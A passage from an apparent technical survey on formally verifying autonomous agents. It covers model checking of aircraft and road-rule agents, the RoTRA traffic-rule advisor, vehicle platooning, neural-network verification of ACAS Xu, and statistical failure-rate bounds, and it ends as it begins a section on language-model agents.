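With the sensor range fixed at 20,000 feet, the model has only one possible run, and the team conceded that checking it looks like ordinary testing. They noted that AJPF checks every step against a formal property and returns a trace if the property fails, but a simulator with an automatic distance check would do much the same. They then let AJPF vary the sensor range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the property held in all 1,001 cases.

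The team also compared the environment model with a detailed flight simulation of the same encounter:

| Model, with a sensor range of 20,000 feet | Minimum separation | Difference from the flight simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Environment model with instant turns | 1,129 feet | 309 feet |
| Environment model with a turn rate | 929 feet | 109 feet |
| Flight simulator | 820 feet | – |

In the first version of the model, the aircraft changed its heading by 10.6° instantly, so it moved out of the intruder's way sooner than the simulated aircraft could. The team measured the turn rate in the simulator, 0.83° per second, and added it to their model. They suspected that part of the remaining difference arose because a real aircraft also has to roll into a turn. When they repeated the check with the corrected model, the property again held for every sensor range.

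Both versions of the environment model overstated the separation, so they could make an unsafe encounter look safe. At a range of 20,000 feet the verdict still holds, because the aircraft stayed 820 feet apart even in the flight simulator. But the team reported the comparison only for that range, and a shorter range leaves less time to turn. Before relying on shorter ranges, engineers would want to compare the models at those ranges, or require more than 500 feet in the environment model to allow for its error. They would also need evidence from real flights, because the simulator is also a model.

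### Why a more realistic model can cover fewer cases

Webster and colleagues explain why a more realistic environment model may not be better in every respect. Suppose a sensor sends the agent a single true-or-false signal for whether an intruder is approaching head-on. If AJPF tries both values whenever the agent polls the sensor, it covers everything the agent could do in response. Adding positions and speeds to the environment can't reveal any further responses, because the agent still receives only true or false.

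A realistic model can hide errors in the agent's plans. If no intruder in the model approaches head-on, the signal for a head-on approach never becomes true, and AJPF never examines the plans for avoiding one. The model for the 500-foot test does contain a head-on intruder, but the alert begins once and ends once, after the aircraft have passed each other. A permissive model also includes an alert that returns as soon as it has cleared and one that never ends, either of which a faulty sensor might produce.

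The choice of model therefore depends on the property. The permissive model covers more of the agent's choices but can't express "500 feet". The physical model can, but its results apply only to the encounters the engineers included. The team's answer is to use several models with different amounts of detail, and to vary more of the quantities in the physical ones, such as the intruder's starting point, speed and heading. The number of encounters to check then grows quickly. With 100 speeds and 100 headings for each of the 1,001 sensor ranges, there would already be about 10 million.

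### NASA's ICAROUS

The decision layer in ICAROUS, a NASA prototype for unmanned aircraft, works in a similar way to a BDI agent, though it isn't one. It consists of handlers for jobs such as taking off, following the flight plan and landing. Each handler has a priority and a trigger, which is a true-or-false condition. An event manager repeatedly evaluates the triggers and runs the active handler with the highest priority.

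*Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (Humphrey and Muñoz, 2024) investigated a fault that the developers already knew about. The handler that should put the aircraft on its flight plan after take-off never started by itself, so the developers had added code to start it manually. Humphrey and Muñoz used SPIN's language to model the decision module, the guidance module and the surrounding simulation software, with a fixed-length flight plan and no other traffic.

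Repairs to the model exposed further problems. The flight-plan handler's trigger required the mission to be in its "flight" stage, but no part of the program ever set that stage. When the researchers added the missing step, the handler started, but then restarted repeatedly and sent the same flight plan each time. After they stopped the repetition, SPIN found that when the landing handler took over, the event manager marked the flight-plan handler as finished without running its closing steps. Once they fixed this, the model satisfied the properties they wanted.

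They then made the same changes in an experimental version of the real code and removed the manual start. This version passed 43 of the 44 integration tests. The failed test involves the traffic-monitoring module, which the model had left out. The proof was about a hand-written description of part of the program, so it couldn't rule out a bad interaction with the rest. AJPF doesn't need such a description of a BDI agent because it runs the agent's own code, but its environment model is still hand-written.

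Humphrey and Muñoz wanted to prove that the aircraft reaches all its waypoints in order, but even with the small model, the formula was too complex for SPIN to complete a full search. Much more memory would not have been enough, so they checked only the last two waypoints. Their model also ran as a single process, like the fast simulation software they based it on. The version for real flight runs its modules concurrently, and timing differences sometimes cause integration tests to fail. SPIN is better suited to that version, but they left it to later work.

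### Choosing a place to land

Some of a pilot's decisions depend on judgement that the rules of the air don't spell out. US Navy helicopter pilots who land on unprepared ground use a checklist called SWEEP, which covers the size and slope of the site, the wind, the elevation, an escape route and the available power. In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (2021), Costello and Xu turned this checklist into a specification for an autonomous helicopter.

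The specification expresses the conditions for a safe landing as ten true-or-false propositions in PVS, a theorem prover. When applied to 11 hypothetical sites, it accepted the one site for which all ten propositions were true and rejected the others, each of which failed on a single proposition. In the decision procedure derived from the specification, the software makes eight yes-or-no assessments before it selects a site. Only one of the 256 possible combinations of results, a pass on all eight, permits an attempt to land. If conditions deteriorate during the approach, the helicopter follows its escape route and starts again.

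The assessments have numerical limits, including a clear circle 75 feet across, a crosswind below 5 knots and a power margin of 10%. The software may choose any landing spot within these limits. An empty football field would have many such spots, and nobody would need to predict which one the software would select. The Executive's plans determine what the Executive does, whereas Costello and Xu's rules only limit what the helicopter's software may do. Certification officials could therefore approve the limits without approving every choice in advance.

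The logic passes a site only if every item on a list passes, so most of the judgement is in assessing the items. A pilot at 200 feet, for example, has to decide whether an object below is a tumbleweed that the rotor will blow away or a bush that could tip the helicopter over. The specification takes the answer as an input. Costello and Xu say that their analysis is not a formal verification of the software, and that a full one would have to validate these assumptions. Four naval commanders with the authority to qualify helicopter pilots agreed that the procedure would be adequate if the assumptions were valid.

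### Has a verified agent flown in service?

None of these studies reports a verified agent of this kind in regular service. The Executive flew only in simulation. Humphrey and Muñoz tried their repairs to ICAROUS in an experimental version of its software, and Costello and Xu left simulation and flight tests for later. Costello, Jewell and Xu wrote in *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* that no method existed for certifying an autonomous vehicle to make decisions reserved for qualified pilots.

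There is a partial precedent in spaceflight. According to Humphrey and Muñoz, engineers used the model checker SPIN to find and correct design errors in critical software components for two NASA missions, Deep Space 1 and the Mars Science Laboratory. The precedent is only partial because finding errors in selected components achieves less than verifying all the choices of the agent in charge.

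## Can road rules be verified in the same way?

A model checker can verify that a car's agent follows a road rule, just as it can for a rule of the air, once someone has turned the rule into conditions that are either true or false. Road rules are harder to turn into such conditions. The UK Highway Code has 307 rules, written for people who can judge a gap in traffic or guess what another driver is about to do. The road study closest to the work on the Executive covers three of these rules.

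### Three junction rules, checked twice

*A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle* (Alves, Dennis and Fisher, 2021) covers the first three of the Code's 14 rules on road junctions. Rule 170 requires drivers to watch for other road users, give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and wait for a safe gap. Rule 171 requires them to stop at a stop sign, and rule 172 to give way at a give-way sign or broken white lines.

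The team first modelled the car, the junction, the signs, the road users and the gaps as five timed automata, which are state machines with clocks, and checked 18 properties in UPPAAL. They then wrote the car's agent in Gwendolen and checked 12 properties in AJPF. All 30 properties held. Each UPPAAL check took at most a hundredth of a second, and each AJPF check took 6 to 10 seconds to cover 703 states.

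| | UPPAAL, on the timed automata | AJPF, on the agent's program |
|---|---|---|
| Typical property | While a road user is crossing, the car has not entered the junction | The agent never enters while it believes there is a road user |
| Could express | Time limits, and where the modelled road user really is | The agent's beliefs, goals and actions |
| Could not express | What the agent believes, or why it acts | Any time limit |

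Neither level included the car's speed or path, collision avoidance, or the decisions of other vehicles. The team matched the automaton to the program by hand, name by name, but did not prove that the two behave alike. Nothing in the program corresponds to the automaton's clocks, so the time limits are proved only for the automaton.

The modellers chose those limits, which didn't come from the Highway Code either. One is that the car waits between 1 and 5 time units. Alves and colleagues conclude that the limits are reasonable enough to inform a digital version of the Code, but the checks support only the narrower claim that the automaton keeps to them.

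Two of the AJPF formulas were meant to show which rules the agent applies, by linking each kind of sign to a goal. As printed, they don't begin with □, so they apply only at the start of a run, before the agent believes it has stopped. An agent that never adopted either goal would also satisfy them. However, the logs of individual runs record which rule the agent selected.

The program also shows that an agent's beliefs may not match what the car does. Rule 171 requires the car to stop, but the plan for a stop sign contains no braking. When the agent perceives the sign, it adds the belief "stopped" and starts to look for road users. The team deliberately left driving out of the model. In a real car, another component would have to brake, and the belief should come from a speed sensor.

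### Rule 170, from English to a plan

Rule 170 includes the instruction "Do not cross or join a road until there is a safe gap". With shortened names, the formula for entering the junction is:

□((watch ∧ ¬crossing ∧ safe gap) ⇒ ((¬crossing ∧ safe gap) U enter))

Here p U q ("p until q") means that q eventually happens and p stays true until then. Whenever the car is watching, nobody is crossing, and there is a safe gap, the formula requires the junction to stay clear and the gap to stay open until the car enters.

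This differs from the English. The rule forbids entering without a safe gap, but the formula applies only when there is one, so a car that pulled out without a gap would not violate it. The formula also requires the gap to last, which is up to the other traffic. The prohibition does appear among the AJPF properties, where it reads roughly:

□(A enter ⇒ (B safe gap ∧ B no road user))

The agent enters only if it believes that there is a safe gap and no road user in the way. In plain words, the plans behind this are:

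```
WHEN  the agent has looked for road users
IF    it believes that there is one
THEN  adopt the belief "junction busy" and wait

WHEN  the agent has looked for road users
IF    it believes that there are none
THEN  adopt the belief "junction free" and check for a safe gap

WHEN  a report of a safe gap arrives
IF    the agent believes that there are no road users
THEN  enter
```

Each condition replaces a judgement that a human driver would make:

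| Words of the rule | What the agent uses | Judgement left to someone else |
|---|---|---|
| "Look all around" | An action that checks a listed square of a grid | Where to look, and for how long |
| Pedestrians who "have started to cross" | "Road user" or "no road user" | Whether a person at the kerb has started to cross |
| A road "into which you are turning" | Nothing; anyone crossing the junction counts | Whose path the car will actually cross |
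| "Give way" | Wait, then look again | How much room to leave |
| A safe gap "large enough" | "Safe gap" or "no safe gap" | How fast the traffic is approaching, and how quickly the car can clear the junction |

In the simulation, the environment chooses "safe gap" or "no safe gap" at random rather than judging whether a gap is safe, and AJPF follows both branches. This is a good test of how the agent responds to each answer, but it can't show whether an answer would be right on a real road.

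The "safe gap" predicate also covers more than its name suggests. An earlier paper by Alves, Dennis and Fisher, *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, uses it for any situation in which the car needs to take extra care, including crossing a box junction and waiting in a lane to turn. An engineer measuring the error rate of this one belief would have to measure several different skills.

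In *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, Schwammberger and Alves (2021) tried to put more of the judgement into the formula. They expressed the same three rules in a logic that can state that a stretch of road is free and how long it is. A critic can then dispute the length, which isn't possible with a bare "safe gap". But someone still has to choose the length, and the logic can't represent a pedestrian's movement. It represents a person who wants to cross as a fixed object, rather like a crosswalk that suddenly blocks the whole road.

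### Why is a safe gap harder than a clearance?

The rule against taxiing without clearance also depends on a belief. But a controller decides whether the aircraft has clearance and announces the decision by radio, so engineers can compare the agent's belief with a recording. A car receives no such announcement when a gap is safe. The UPPAAL model avoids this difficulty by having the junction send the car a signal to enter, much as a control tower would.

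In its work on automated vehicles, the Law Commission of England and Wales listed "extra care" and a "safe gap" among the indeterminate terms that need interpretation, according to Alves and colleagues. Engineers can replace some terms like these with numbers, though the duty to be considerate is much harder to quantify. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a version of Germany's safe-distance rule that depends on the speed of the vehicle in front and how hard each vehicle can brake. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), once a rule has numbers, some temporal logics can also measure how close a car comes to breaking it.

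Courts also add to what a rule means. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses 20 rules from German court decisions about a single road marking, the solid white line. A formula based only on the text of the traffic regulations would miss much of what the courts added.

Rules can also conflict. In the Highway Code, a police officer's directions override temporary signs, which override permanent signs, which override everyday rules. A program can apply a fixed ranking like this, and *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) similarly sorts parts of UK and US traffic law into four levels by how mandatory they are. But no ranking settles who should go first when two drivers are each waiting for the other, which people usually resolve with a wave of the hand.

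Some rules are defeasible, meaning they apply unless there is a good enough reason to set them aside. Sartor and Wyner, in *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, give the example of a driver who moves past a red light to make room for an emergency vehicle. They note that nobody can list every such exception in advance, so in their proposal the car may supply its own justification, and a separate program called a validator decides afterwards whether to impose a penalty.

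This makes the rule more realistic but much weaker as a property to verify. In their printed example, the duty to stop at a stop sign lapses if the car has any justification, and being short of time counts as one. A checker could prove that the car always stops unless it has an exception, but a car that was always short of time would satisfy that property without ever stopping. Sartor and Wyner describe this part as a proof of concept. A safer version would need a closed list of acceptable justifications, which would again leave out the cases nobody foresaw.

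Other people's intentions are a recurring problem. An approaching driver may slow down to let the car out, or speed up and close the gap. The aircraft team met the same problem with an intruder about to turn left, but on the road it arises at almost every junction. The wording of rule 170 that Sartor and Wyner quote also protects pedestrians who are "waiting to cross", so an agent that followed it would need a belief about whether a person standing at the kerb wants to cross.

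### The Rules of the Road Advisor

One response to these difficulties is to have the authored program advise the car and leave the decision to the car. Collenette, Dennis and Fisher took this approach with the Rules of the Road Advisor (RoTRA), described in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022). They analysed all 307 rules of the Highway Code by hand and wrote 313 rules in Prolog, a logic programming language.

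The car sends RoTRA its beliefs, intentions and a context, either "standard" or "emergency". A rule applies if the context matches and the car has sent every belief and intention the rule lists. RoTRA collects the actions from all the rules that apply and marks each one "must" if the law requires it or "should" if the Code only recommends it. For a car that has left the fog but still has its fog lights on, the answer includes "must: fog lights off". A query about a red light took about a millisecond.

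The team tried RoTRA with simple simulated cars in three situations: a traffic light, a slow vehicle ahead, and a right turn across oncoming traffic. One car obeyed all the advice. Another, called "morally bankrupt", obeyed only the actions marked "must". Both stopped at red lights and overtook safely, but the second car stayed in the overtaking lane afterwards and made its right turn in front of oncoming traffic. The researchers would have failed it on a driving test, although they considered its driving technically legal.

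Even that verdict is generous. RoTRA also returns "must" actions that the law requires, such as driving with consideration for others. The second car was supposed to obey every "must", but nobody had defined consideration in a form the car could act on. Collenette and colleagues suggest that following the more specific "should" advice can partly substitute for such duties.

An adviser has advantages over a decision-maker. It can work with any control system, including a neural network whose manufacturer keeps the code secret, and a car that crosses a border can load another country's rules. The record of queries and answers also helps investigators after an incident. They can examine the car's sensors if it sent a false belief, or its decision-making if it ignored correct advice.

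The guarantee about choices is lost because a car may ignore RoTRA. Collenette and colleagues propose using AJPF to prove that a car's agent never ignores a "must", but they did not do this, and it would require an agent that AJPF can run. They also didn't check whether the rules conflict, and no car could obey two incompatible "must" actions.

The advice also depends on what the car reports. The researchers assume that its reports are truthful, and mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which cars behaved differently under test, as a reason regulators can't take this for granted. A car could also leave out a belief by mistake. The rules that need that belief then don't apply, and RoTRA gives no warning that anything is missing. A difference in spelling could have the same effect. The paper's printed examples have both "visibilityClear" and "visibility_clear", which an exact match would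 treat as different facts.

### How much of the code do these studies cover?

Sartor and Wyner distinguish two approaches to formalising traffic law. Some researchers verify a few rules closely, while others represent a large part of the code and have to deal with its exceptions and vague terms. Their own work takes the broader approach, though so far it covers only junction rules. So does an earlier system by Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, in which separate monitoring agents record possible violations by simulated vehicles.

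| Study | Rules covered | What the researchers did with them |
|---|---|---|
| Alves and colleagues | 3 of the Highway Code's 307 | Model-checked an agent against them |
| Schwammberger and Alves | The same 3 | Wrote them in a spatial logic |
| Collenette and colleagues | All 307 analysed, 313 Prolog rules written | Advised simulated cars, without formal verification |
| Sartor and Wyner | A subset, drawn from the 14 junction rules | Simulated cars that reason about exceptions |
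| Zin and colleagues | 20 rules about one German road marking | Had a language model translate them into Prolog |

RoTRA doesn't cover the whole Code, despite the figure of 313. Some rules needed several Prolog entries and others got none, such as one on mobility scooters and one on drivers wearing tinted glasses. None of these studies verified an agent against more than three rules.

Writing the formulas takes a lot of expert time, so Zin and colleagues tried to automate it. GPT-4.1 translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly when the prompt made it describe the road scene before writing any logic. With simpler prompts, it translated 12 and 11 correctly. GPT-4.1 was already old when the study appeared, and newer models may do better. But translation errors are dangerous because a model checker can't detect them and would check the car against the wrong rule.

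### Platoons, where engineers write the rules

Verification has gone further for vehicle platoons, convoys in which vehicles automatically follow a leader driven by a professional. *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) starts from requirements for joining and leaving. A vehicle may change lanes to join only after the leader has agreed. Its automatic steering may switch on only when it is close enough to the vehicle in front. Except in an emergency, it may not leave without the leader's permission, and it must keep its automatic control on until it has reached the maximum spacing.

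These requirements are much more like a taxi clearance than a safe gap. Engineers designed the procedure for machines, and each vehicle transmits its intentions by radio, so the others don't have to infer them. The leader also doesn't let one vehicle join while another is leaving, because two gaps could then open at once and the platoon might close up onto the vehicle that was still joining.

Even so, AJPF could not check a whole platoon. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016 preprint) reports that some properties of a single agent took 12 hours to check. The team therefore split the verification compositionally, as in the rescue robot work. AJPF checked one vehicle's real agent program, with a simplified stand-in for the other vehicles, and UPPAAL checked a timed model of the whole platoon. A follow-up, *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions,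 Space and Time* (2018), also treats space separately.

Unlike the junction agent, the program that Kamali and colleagues verified also ran in tests on real hardware. Their proof assumes that the vehicle's controls and its interactions with the environment work correctly, an assumption they supported with engineering analysis and simulation. The procedure leaves the lane change to a human driver, who has to judge whether there is a safe gap.

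## What can be proved about a learned policy?

Once training ends, a learned policy is a fixed calculation, so it is possible to prove things about it even though it has no plans or guards to check. In neural-network verification, an engineer specifies a range for each input and a condition on the outputs. A solver then tries either to prove that the outputs meet the condition for every input within those ranges or to find a counterexample, which is an input within the ranges whose output breaks the condition, but it sometimes runs out of time before doing either.

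A proof of this kind covers infinitely many inputs, which testing can't do. It applies only to inputs inside the box, and only to conditions that someone can write as a formula.

### Splitting and bounding

Many of the networks that researchers verify consist mostly of units called ReLUs. A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive (the active state) or zero if it isn't (the inactive state). If the state of every unit were fixed, the whole network would reduce to linear arithmetic, which standard methods handle quickly, but the states depend on the input.

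Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain their solver with a network that has one input, x, and two ReLUs. One unit receives x, the other receives −x, and the output y is the sum of what they pass on:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

(The paper describes the output as equal to the input, which is true for the inputs from 0 to 1 that it considers.) Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 1. The solver can split the problem into one case for each combination of states:

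| First unit | Second unit | Inputs that allow this | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| Active | Active | Only 0, on the boundary | 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | Only 0 | 0 |

The property holds in every case. But each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

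Bounding avoids some of this work. If x is between −1 and 1, each unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This proves that y never exceeds 3, but not that it never exceeds 1, because the calculation allows both units to output 1 at once, which no single input can cause.

The solver can combine the two methods by splitting on the first unit and then recalculating the bounds. If that unit is active, x is between 0 and 1, so the second unit outputs 0 and y is at most 1. If it is inactive, x is between −1 and 0, and y is again at most 1. Two cases are enough because the state of one unit determines the state of the other. A smaller input box can make splitting unnecessary. If x were between 0.2 and 1, the bounds alone would determine the state of both units.

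Reluplex looks for a counterexample by letting the values inside the network be temporarily inconsistent and then repairing them. It delays splitting on a unit until it has repaired that unit five times. On the networks Katz and colleagues tested, splitting on about 10% of the units was often enough for the bounds to settle the rest.

### One property of ACAS Xu

Those networks were an early prototype of ACAS Xu, whose task is close to the Executive's head-on rule. The 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes, compared with more than 2 gigabytes for the lookup table they approximate. Each network has 300 ReLUs and five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five advisories, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

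One of the properties is about an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. In numbers, the box is:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | Within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Relative heading | At least 3.10 radians, which is within 2.4° of exactly opposite |
| Own speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second |

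The condition is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks to which the property applied, in just under eight hours altogether.

Like the guarantees for the Executive, this one is about a choice given its inputs. It is quite weak. It rules out one advisory but doesn't require a right turn, and it doesn't apply to an intruder 1,900 feet away. Aircraft approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second cover 1,800 feet in less than a second, and the strongest advisory turns the aircraft by only 3° per second, so even the best advisory could do little at that distance. The property is a sensible check for an absurd answer, but it gives little evidence that the system avoids collisions.

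Across ten properties, Reluplex proved 130 of 171 combinations of property and network, refuted 36 and ran out of time on 5. Thirty-five of the refutations involved the same property, which requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. Katz and colleagues report that violating this property was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. As with the rules of the air, a failed check can mean that the formula was wrong. The other refutation found an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, and the team planned to retrain that network.

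*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in that year's set, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The set includes a property about strong turns that Reluplex had failed to settle.

### What verifiers can handle now

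*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest annual competition, held in Lisbon, which again compared tools on scale and speed. In 2025, seven tools competed on 25 sets of problems. The table shows how many problems the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled by proof or counterexample in six of those sets.

| Task of the network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Settled |
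|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | Suitable advisories throughout a range of encounters | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | Two conditions hold in every state within set limits | 12 of 12 |
| Sentence filters | 4,000 | 30 | One class for a whole region around rewordings of a sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 125 of 200 |
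| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | Same label after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every problem about a network with 138 million parameters, but only 125 of 200 about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Transformers include operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The problems also differ in how much the inputs may change, and the people who set the transformer and CIFAR-100 problems deliberately left out easy ones.

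The proof for the sentence filters covers only a small classifier, not the separate language model that first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. More than half of the 1,080 properties were false.

Verifiers make mistakes. One set of 50 problems contained only false properties, whose counterexamples were deliberately hard to find. The tools that came second and fourth overall reported proofs for 12 and 18 of them, respectively. The organisers also found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. They eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, an engineer who needs the result for a safety case should at least run more than one verifier.

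### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties covers a single advisory, but avoiding a collision takes a series of advisories. Each advisory changes the aircraft's path, which changes the next inputs to the network. To verify this closed loop, engineers need a model of how the aircraft and the intruder move.

A common method is reachability analysis. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, a 2020 paper that models the ACAS Xu controller, defines the reachable states at a given time as all the states the system could be in at that time after starting from a permitted state. If no reachable state is unsafe at any time up to a chosen horizon, the system is safe for that long, provided the model is right.

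The exact set of reachable states soon becomes too complicated to compute, so tools usually enclose it in a simpler shape that also contains some states the system can't reach. The next step starts from the whole shape, so it carries those extra states forward and adds more.

Suppose a drone starts up to 1 metre to the left or right of its path, and at every step its controller measures the error and corrects half of it. The error is at most 0.5 metres after one step and about 1 millimetre after ten. A verification tool that keeps only the range of the error and the range of the correction loses the link between them, so it has to allow for a drone that is 1 metre to the right and moves another half metre to the right. Its bound is 1.5 metres after one step and about 58 metres after ten. This bound is valid but too loose to prove that the drone stays near its path.

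Practical tools keep more of the link than this, so their bounds loosen more slowly. Still, *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) lists approximation error that accumulates over many steps as an open problem. Engineers can divide the set of starting states into smaller boxes, which tightens the bounds but takes more computing time.

*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports closed-loop proofs for two sets of networks inspired by the ACAS X prototypes. The proofs assume limits on how the aircraft move and how pilots respond. Allowing for errors of up to 5% in the measured position made one part of the calculation take about a hundred times as long.

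In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) divided the prototype's possible states into small cells and worked backwards from the unsafe ones. They found the system unsafe even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder that only flies straight. Real flights may break these assumptions, which would weaken a proof of safety. But they make a finding of danger more convincing, because the system failed under conditions that should have been easy. The finding applies to an early prototype, but it shows that a network can satisfy many properties about single advisories and still be part of an unsafe system.

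The safety certificates in the competition avoid the problem of loosening bounds. A certificate marks out a region of states, and the verifier must prove that every state in the region is safe and that one step from any of them stays in the region. A system that starts in the region then never leaves it, so a proof about one step covers a run of any length. But these certificates were for systems described by only two to six numbers. The proof also relies on the equations of motion, so an error in them would undermine the result. Another approach, which doesn't require a proof about the network, is to add an authored shield that overrides the network's unsafe outputs.

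### No formula for a pedestrian

The ACAS Xu properties are easy to write because each input has a plain meaning, such as a distance in feet. A camera image consists only of brightness values, 3,072 of them for even a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, and nobody has a formula over those values that is true exactly when the image shows a pedestrian. Engineers train a network on examples partly because they can't write that formula.

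Most proofs about image classifiers therefore concern local robustness. Such a proof shows that the label of a given image stays the same when no pixel value changes by more than a small amount, δ. In the transformer problems, δ is 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

A robustness proof doesn't show that the network's label is correct. If the network mistakes a pedestrian for a post, a proof around that image shows that it makes the same mistake on every nearby image. The two transformers in the competition labelled only about 60% of unaltered test images correctly. The proofs also cover only small neighbourhoods around chosen images, and the next image from a moving car will almost certainly be outside all of them.

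Some researchers study changes to the camera or the scene instead of changes to pixels. In one set of problems in the competition, a camera looking at an object indoors moves very slightly, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards. Another set adds a second network that generates road images from the distance to the vehicle ahead and four numbers that describe the surroundings. Because the distance is an input, engineers can check whether the distance estimated from the image is close to it. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't cover a vehicle half hidden by spray if the generator never produces one.

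An authored agent avoids this problem because a classifier supplies its beliefs, such as "road user", but engineers then have to decide how much to trust the classifier's confidence.

### Estimating the failure rate instead

Engineers can test a self-driving car without a formula that defines a pedestrian, as long as someone can recognise a failure, such as the car not stopping for a person. They can then run the system many times and use the results to estimate an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail.

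Suppose the system fails with probability p on each run and the runs are independent. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1% and n is 3,000, this comes to just under 5%. A system with a failure rate above 0.1% would therefore pass all 3,000 runs less than 5% of the time, so a clean record rules out such rates at 95% confidence. For large n, the limit is close to 3 divided by n:

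| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% |
| 3 million | About one in a million |

A single failure in 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 0.16%. If the engineers retrain the network to correct the failure, they need new runs. They can't keep retraining until a version passes the same 3,000 tests, because the tests would then have helped to select that version. They also have to repeat any proofs after retraining.

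Katz and colleagues argue that the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work on collision avoidance aren't enough to prove that a network has no faulty behaviour. They are right, since a fault could lie between the tested points. But if 1.5 million independent encounters all ended safely, the failure rate for encounters drawn in the same way would be below about two in a million. For many purposes, that bound would be more useful than a proof that the network never advises "clear of conflict" in the last second before a collision.

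A low failure rate per step can mean a much higher failure rate per run. If a policy fails on 0.1% of its steps and the steps are independent, it has about a 4.9% chance of failing at least once in 50 steps (1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.049) and about a 63% chance over 1,000 steps. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate of a 50-step run down to 0.1%, engineers need about 150,000 steps, or 3,000 complete runs, without a failure.

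Test cases are often not independent. In a set of 3,000 images from 30 drives, images from the same drive share weather, streets and a camera. If the conditions of each drive largely determine whether the network fails, the images provide little more evidence than 30 independent trials, and a test with no failures can only bound the failure rate at about 10%.

The steps of a run are rarely independent either. Low sun may blind a camera for many steps in a row. If every step has a 0.1% chance of failure, this clustering can't raise the chance of at least one failure in 50 steps above 5% (50 times 0.1%). But it makes several failures more likely to occur together, which may be much more dangerous than one. The larger worry is that the failure rate doesn't stay at 0.1%. A small steering error can put a car in a position that was rare in its training data, where another error is more likely.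 Testing complete runs avoids having to calculate their failure rate from a per-step rate, because each run already includes the consequences of its own errors.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the engineers drew their tests from. A failure rate measured in dry weather may be wrong in snow, and a rate measured among human drivers may change when more of the other cars are automated. Engineers can draw new tests when they notice such a change, but they may notice it only after failures begin.

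The calculation is least useful against an opponent who chooses the inputs. If one image in a million makes the network fail, random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker can search for such an image and use it every time. A robustness proof is more useful here because it rules out every failure within its box, including rare ones that an attacker might search for, but the attacker can still choose an input outside the box.

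## What evidence can be had about a language-model agent itself?

Researchers have plenty of evidence about how particular language-model agents behave, but none of it is the kind of result AJPF gave for the Executive. That result relied on three features of the program: its inputs came from a finite list, its plans stated the conditions for each choice, and the guard it tested caused the choice. A similar result for a language-model agent would need a counterpart to each feature. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, check and restrict such agents, and found no system that gives formally grounded safety guarantees for an agent's plan over a whole task.

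### Inputs that nobody can list

The Executive's head-on sensor could send it only true or false. A language-model agent reads text, including the user's request, web pages, emails and the output of its tools. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes), there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token messages. Most models also choose each token partly at random, so a checker would have to follow many continuations of every message.

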